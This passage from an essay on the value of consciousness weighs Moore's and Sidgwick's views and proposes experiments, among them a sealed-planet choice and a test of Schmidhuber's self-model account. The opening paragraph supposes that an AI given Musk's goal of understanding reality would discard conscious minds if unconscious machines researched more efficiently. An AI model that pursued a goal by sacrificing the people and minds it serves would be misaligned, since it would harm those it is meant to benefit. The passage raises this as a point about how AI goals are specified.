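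The last row is Musk's. He presents consciousness as a means to understanding reality, so an AI pursuing that understanding would drop it if unconscious machines did research more efficiently. If he wants consciousness for its own sake, that is a second goal, which protects minds in a way that curiosity doesn't. The second goal needs its own definition and a weight against the first. It also needs to account for happiness, because a trillion miserable minds of a thousand different kinds would still have great scope and scale.

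### What could change people's minds

Researchers could improve on Moore's example by asking people to choose between two sealed planets, one covered in moss and ferns and the other in rubble. They would state that neither planet has or will ever have anything that can feel, and that a machine will carry out the choice and then delete its record of it. If most people stopped caring which planet existed, Moore's side would lose much of its evidence. If they still chose the ferns, the researchers could ask how long a mild headache they would accept to make sure that planet existed. Moore's early view implies that some headache would be worth it, at least for a large enough planet, while Sidgwick's implies that none would.

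A lasting preference for the ferns would not refute Sidgwick. Green valleys meant food and water to our ancestors, so we would probably like the thought of them even if unseen valleys were worthless. The badness of pain is harder to explain away like this, because someone in pain knows it is bad without imagining anything. This difference favors Sidgwick, though it doesn't prove that nothing else matters.

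People who agree with Sidgwick might change their minds about particular worlds without giving up the principle. If scientists found good evidence that insects or even plants have faint experiences, Sidgwick's supporters would no longer count a forest without people or large animals as empty.

Part of Schmidhuber's argument is testable now. Researchers could train one compressor on video that shows a robot's own arm and another on video that doesn't, then look inside each for a code that stands for the robot. Testing whether such a code explains consciousness would require studying people. Researchers could look for the brain's representation of the self and check whether it becomes inactive whenever someone loses consciousness under anesthesia, and whether it stays active in volunteers who say that their self has vanished. If it became inactive while the volunteers still had vivid experiences,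 Schmidhuber's account would be wrong about people, and there would be little reason to trust it about machines.
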